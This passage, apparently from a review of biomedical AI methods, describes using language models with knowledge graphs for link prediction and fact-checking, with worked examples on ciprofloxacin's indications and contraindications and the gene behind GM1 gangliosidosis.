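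Models can also suggest links that a graph lacks. In *Scientific Language Models for Biomedical Knowledge Base Completion*, Nadkarni, Wadden and colleagues (2021) gave BERT-style models the names and descriptions of two entities, such as aspirin and headache, and trained them to score how likely a link was. They hid a tenth of the links in each of three graphs for testing and ranked every hidden link against false ones of the same type. The measure was mean reciprocal rank:

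MRR = (1/*N*) Σ_*i* 1/rank_*i*

where *N* is the number of rankings. A true link that comes first contributes 1 and one that comes fourth contributes 0.25. The scores below are multiplied by 100.

| Best result from | RepoDB (drugs and diseases) | Hetionet (also genes, symptoms, side effects) | MSI (also proteins and biological functions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| one graph model | 62.3 | 50.6 | 40.3 |
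| one language model | 60.8 | 51.7 | 34.3 |
| two graph models | 65.2 | 65.3 | 45.2 |
| a graph model and a language model | 70.6 | 70.3 | 48.5 |

A version of PubMedBERT was the best language model on all three graphs. Adding a language model to a graph model raised the score by 13% to 36% over the best single model. Part of that gain comes from combining any two models, and adding a language model gained 3 to 5 points over adding a second graph model. The language model could connect "echocardiogram" with the heart from the descriptions alone. It can also score a new drug from its description, which a graph model cannot do because it has no vector for an entity outside its training data.

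These scores don't show that a suggested link is true, so even a high-ranking suggestion needs confirmation from a paper or a curator before it goes into a database.

A database can also be used to check a model's answers. *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents FAITH, which splits an answer into single claims and matches the names to UMLS identifiers, so that "haemoptysis" and "hemoptysis" count as one symptom. It then finds the shortest path in UMLS between the two entities in each claim and scores the claim from −1 (contradicted) to 1 (well supported). The score depends on the path's length and on how closely its relations match the claim. The relations matter because an indication and a contraindication can both link a drug directly to a disease.

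FAITH's scores agreed with clinicians' judgments considerably better than the other automatic measures did. It labels a claim "unverifiable" if a name in it has no match in UMLS, and leaves such claims out of the average. An answer with one confirmed claim and nine unverifiable ones could therefore score well, so the score is best read alongside the number of unverifiable claims.

### Three questions worked through

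Rayeed and colleagues propose a system that decides whether a question concerns benefit or safety, checks whether the source contains the condition, and then either answers with a citation or declines and tells the user where it looked. They tested only the routing step, but the other steps are sensible. The examples below adapt this procedure to questions about the antibiotic ciprofloxacin and the inherited disease GM1 gangliosidosis.

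A database such as PrimeKG is a good place to start when looking up the indications for ciprofloxacin. Rayeed and colleagues recommend ordinary prose for questions about benefits. Prose works well for confirming a single use but not for compiling a complete list, partly because articles often mention only a broad group such as "bacterial infections". Rayeed and colleagues traced three indications for ciprofloxacin. They found shigellosis in PubMed abstracts and conjunctivitis, which the drug treats as eye drops, in the FDA labels, but they did not find "infectious diarrheal disease" in any text source.

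A model can then suggest uses that the database lacks. The user can check each suggestion against the indications section of the drug's label, which also separates approved uses from off-label ones. A suggested use that appears in no source is a sign of failure, as is a list that changes when the user types the brand name.

A reader who needs to know who must avoid ciprofloxacin should consult the database's contraindications and the whole label, rather than rely on the model's memory. PrimeKG's contraindications include peripheral neuropathy (nerve damage) and adult-onset myasthenia gravis. The label's boxed warning mentions peripheral neuropathy and the worsening of myasthenia gravis. The reader can check each condition by searching the label for its name and its broader name, then reading the sentence to confirm that it concerns ciprofloxacin, not another ingredient, and to see whether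 it forbids the drug or advises caution. If the database gives a subtype and the label gives the whole disease, the whole disease is the safer answer.

A model's answer fails if it is narrower than the label. For example, Qwen2.5-7B chose "myasthenia gravis with thymus hyperplasia" from memory and kept that answer after reading a passage from the label. An empty list of contraindications also fails if the program read only the section headed "Contraindications". If neither the database nor the label mentions a patient's condition, the system should decline to answer and refer the question to a pharmacist, because a missing entry is not evidence that the drug is safe.

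The genes involved in GM1 gangliosidosis should be looked up in curated links between genes and diseases, either in a single database such as CTD or through a federated service. A model can then turn the results into a readable answer, and BTE-RAG gained most on this kind of question. The answer should be a real gene symbol, its source should state that the gene causes the disease rather than merely mention both, and another name for the disease should lead to the same gene. The right answer here is GLB1. Signs of failure include Bio-LM's "GM1 gene", which was copied from the disease's name, and a well-known gene such as TP53 turning up for unrelated diseases. If the database has no gene for a rare disease, a model's suggestion can help a curator decide which papers to read first.
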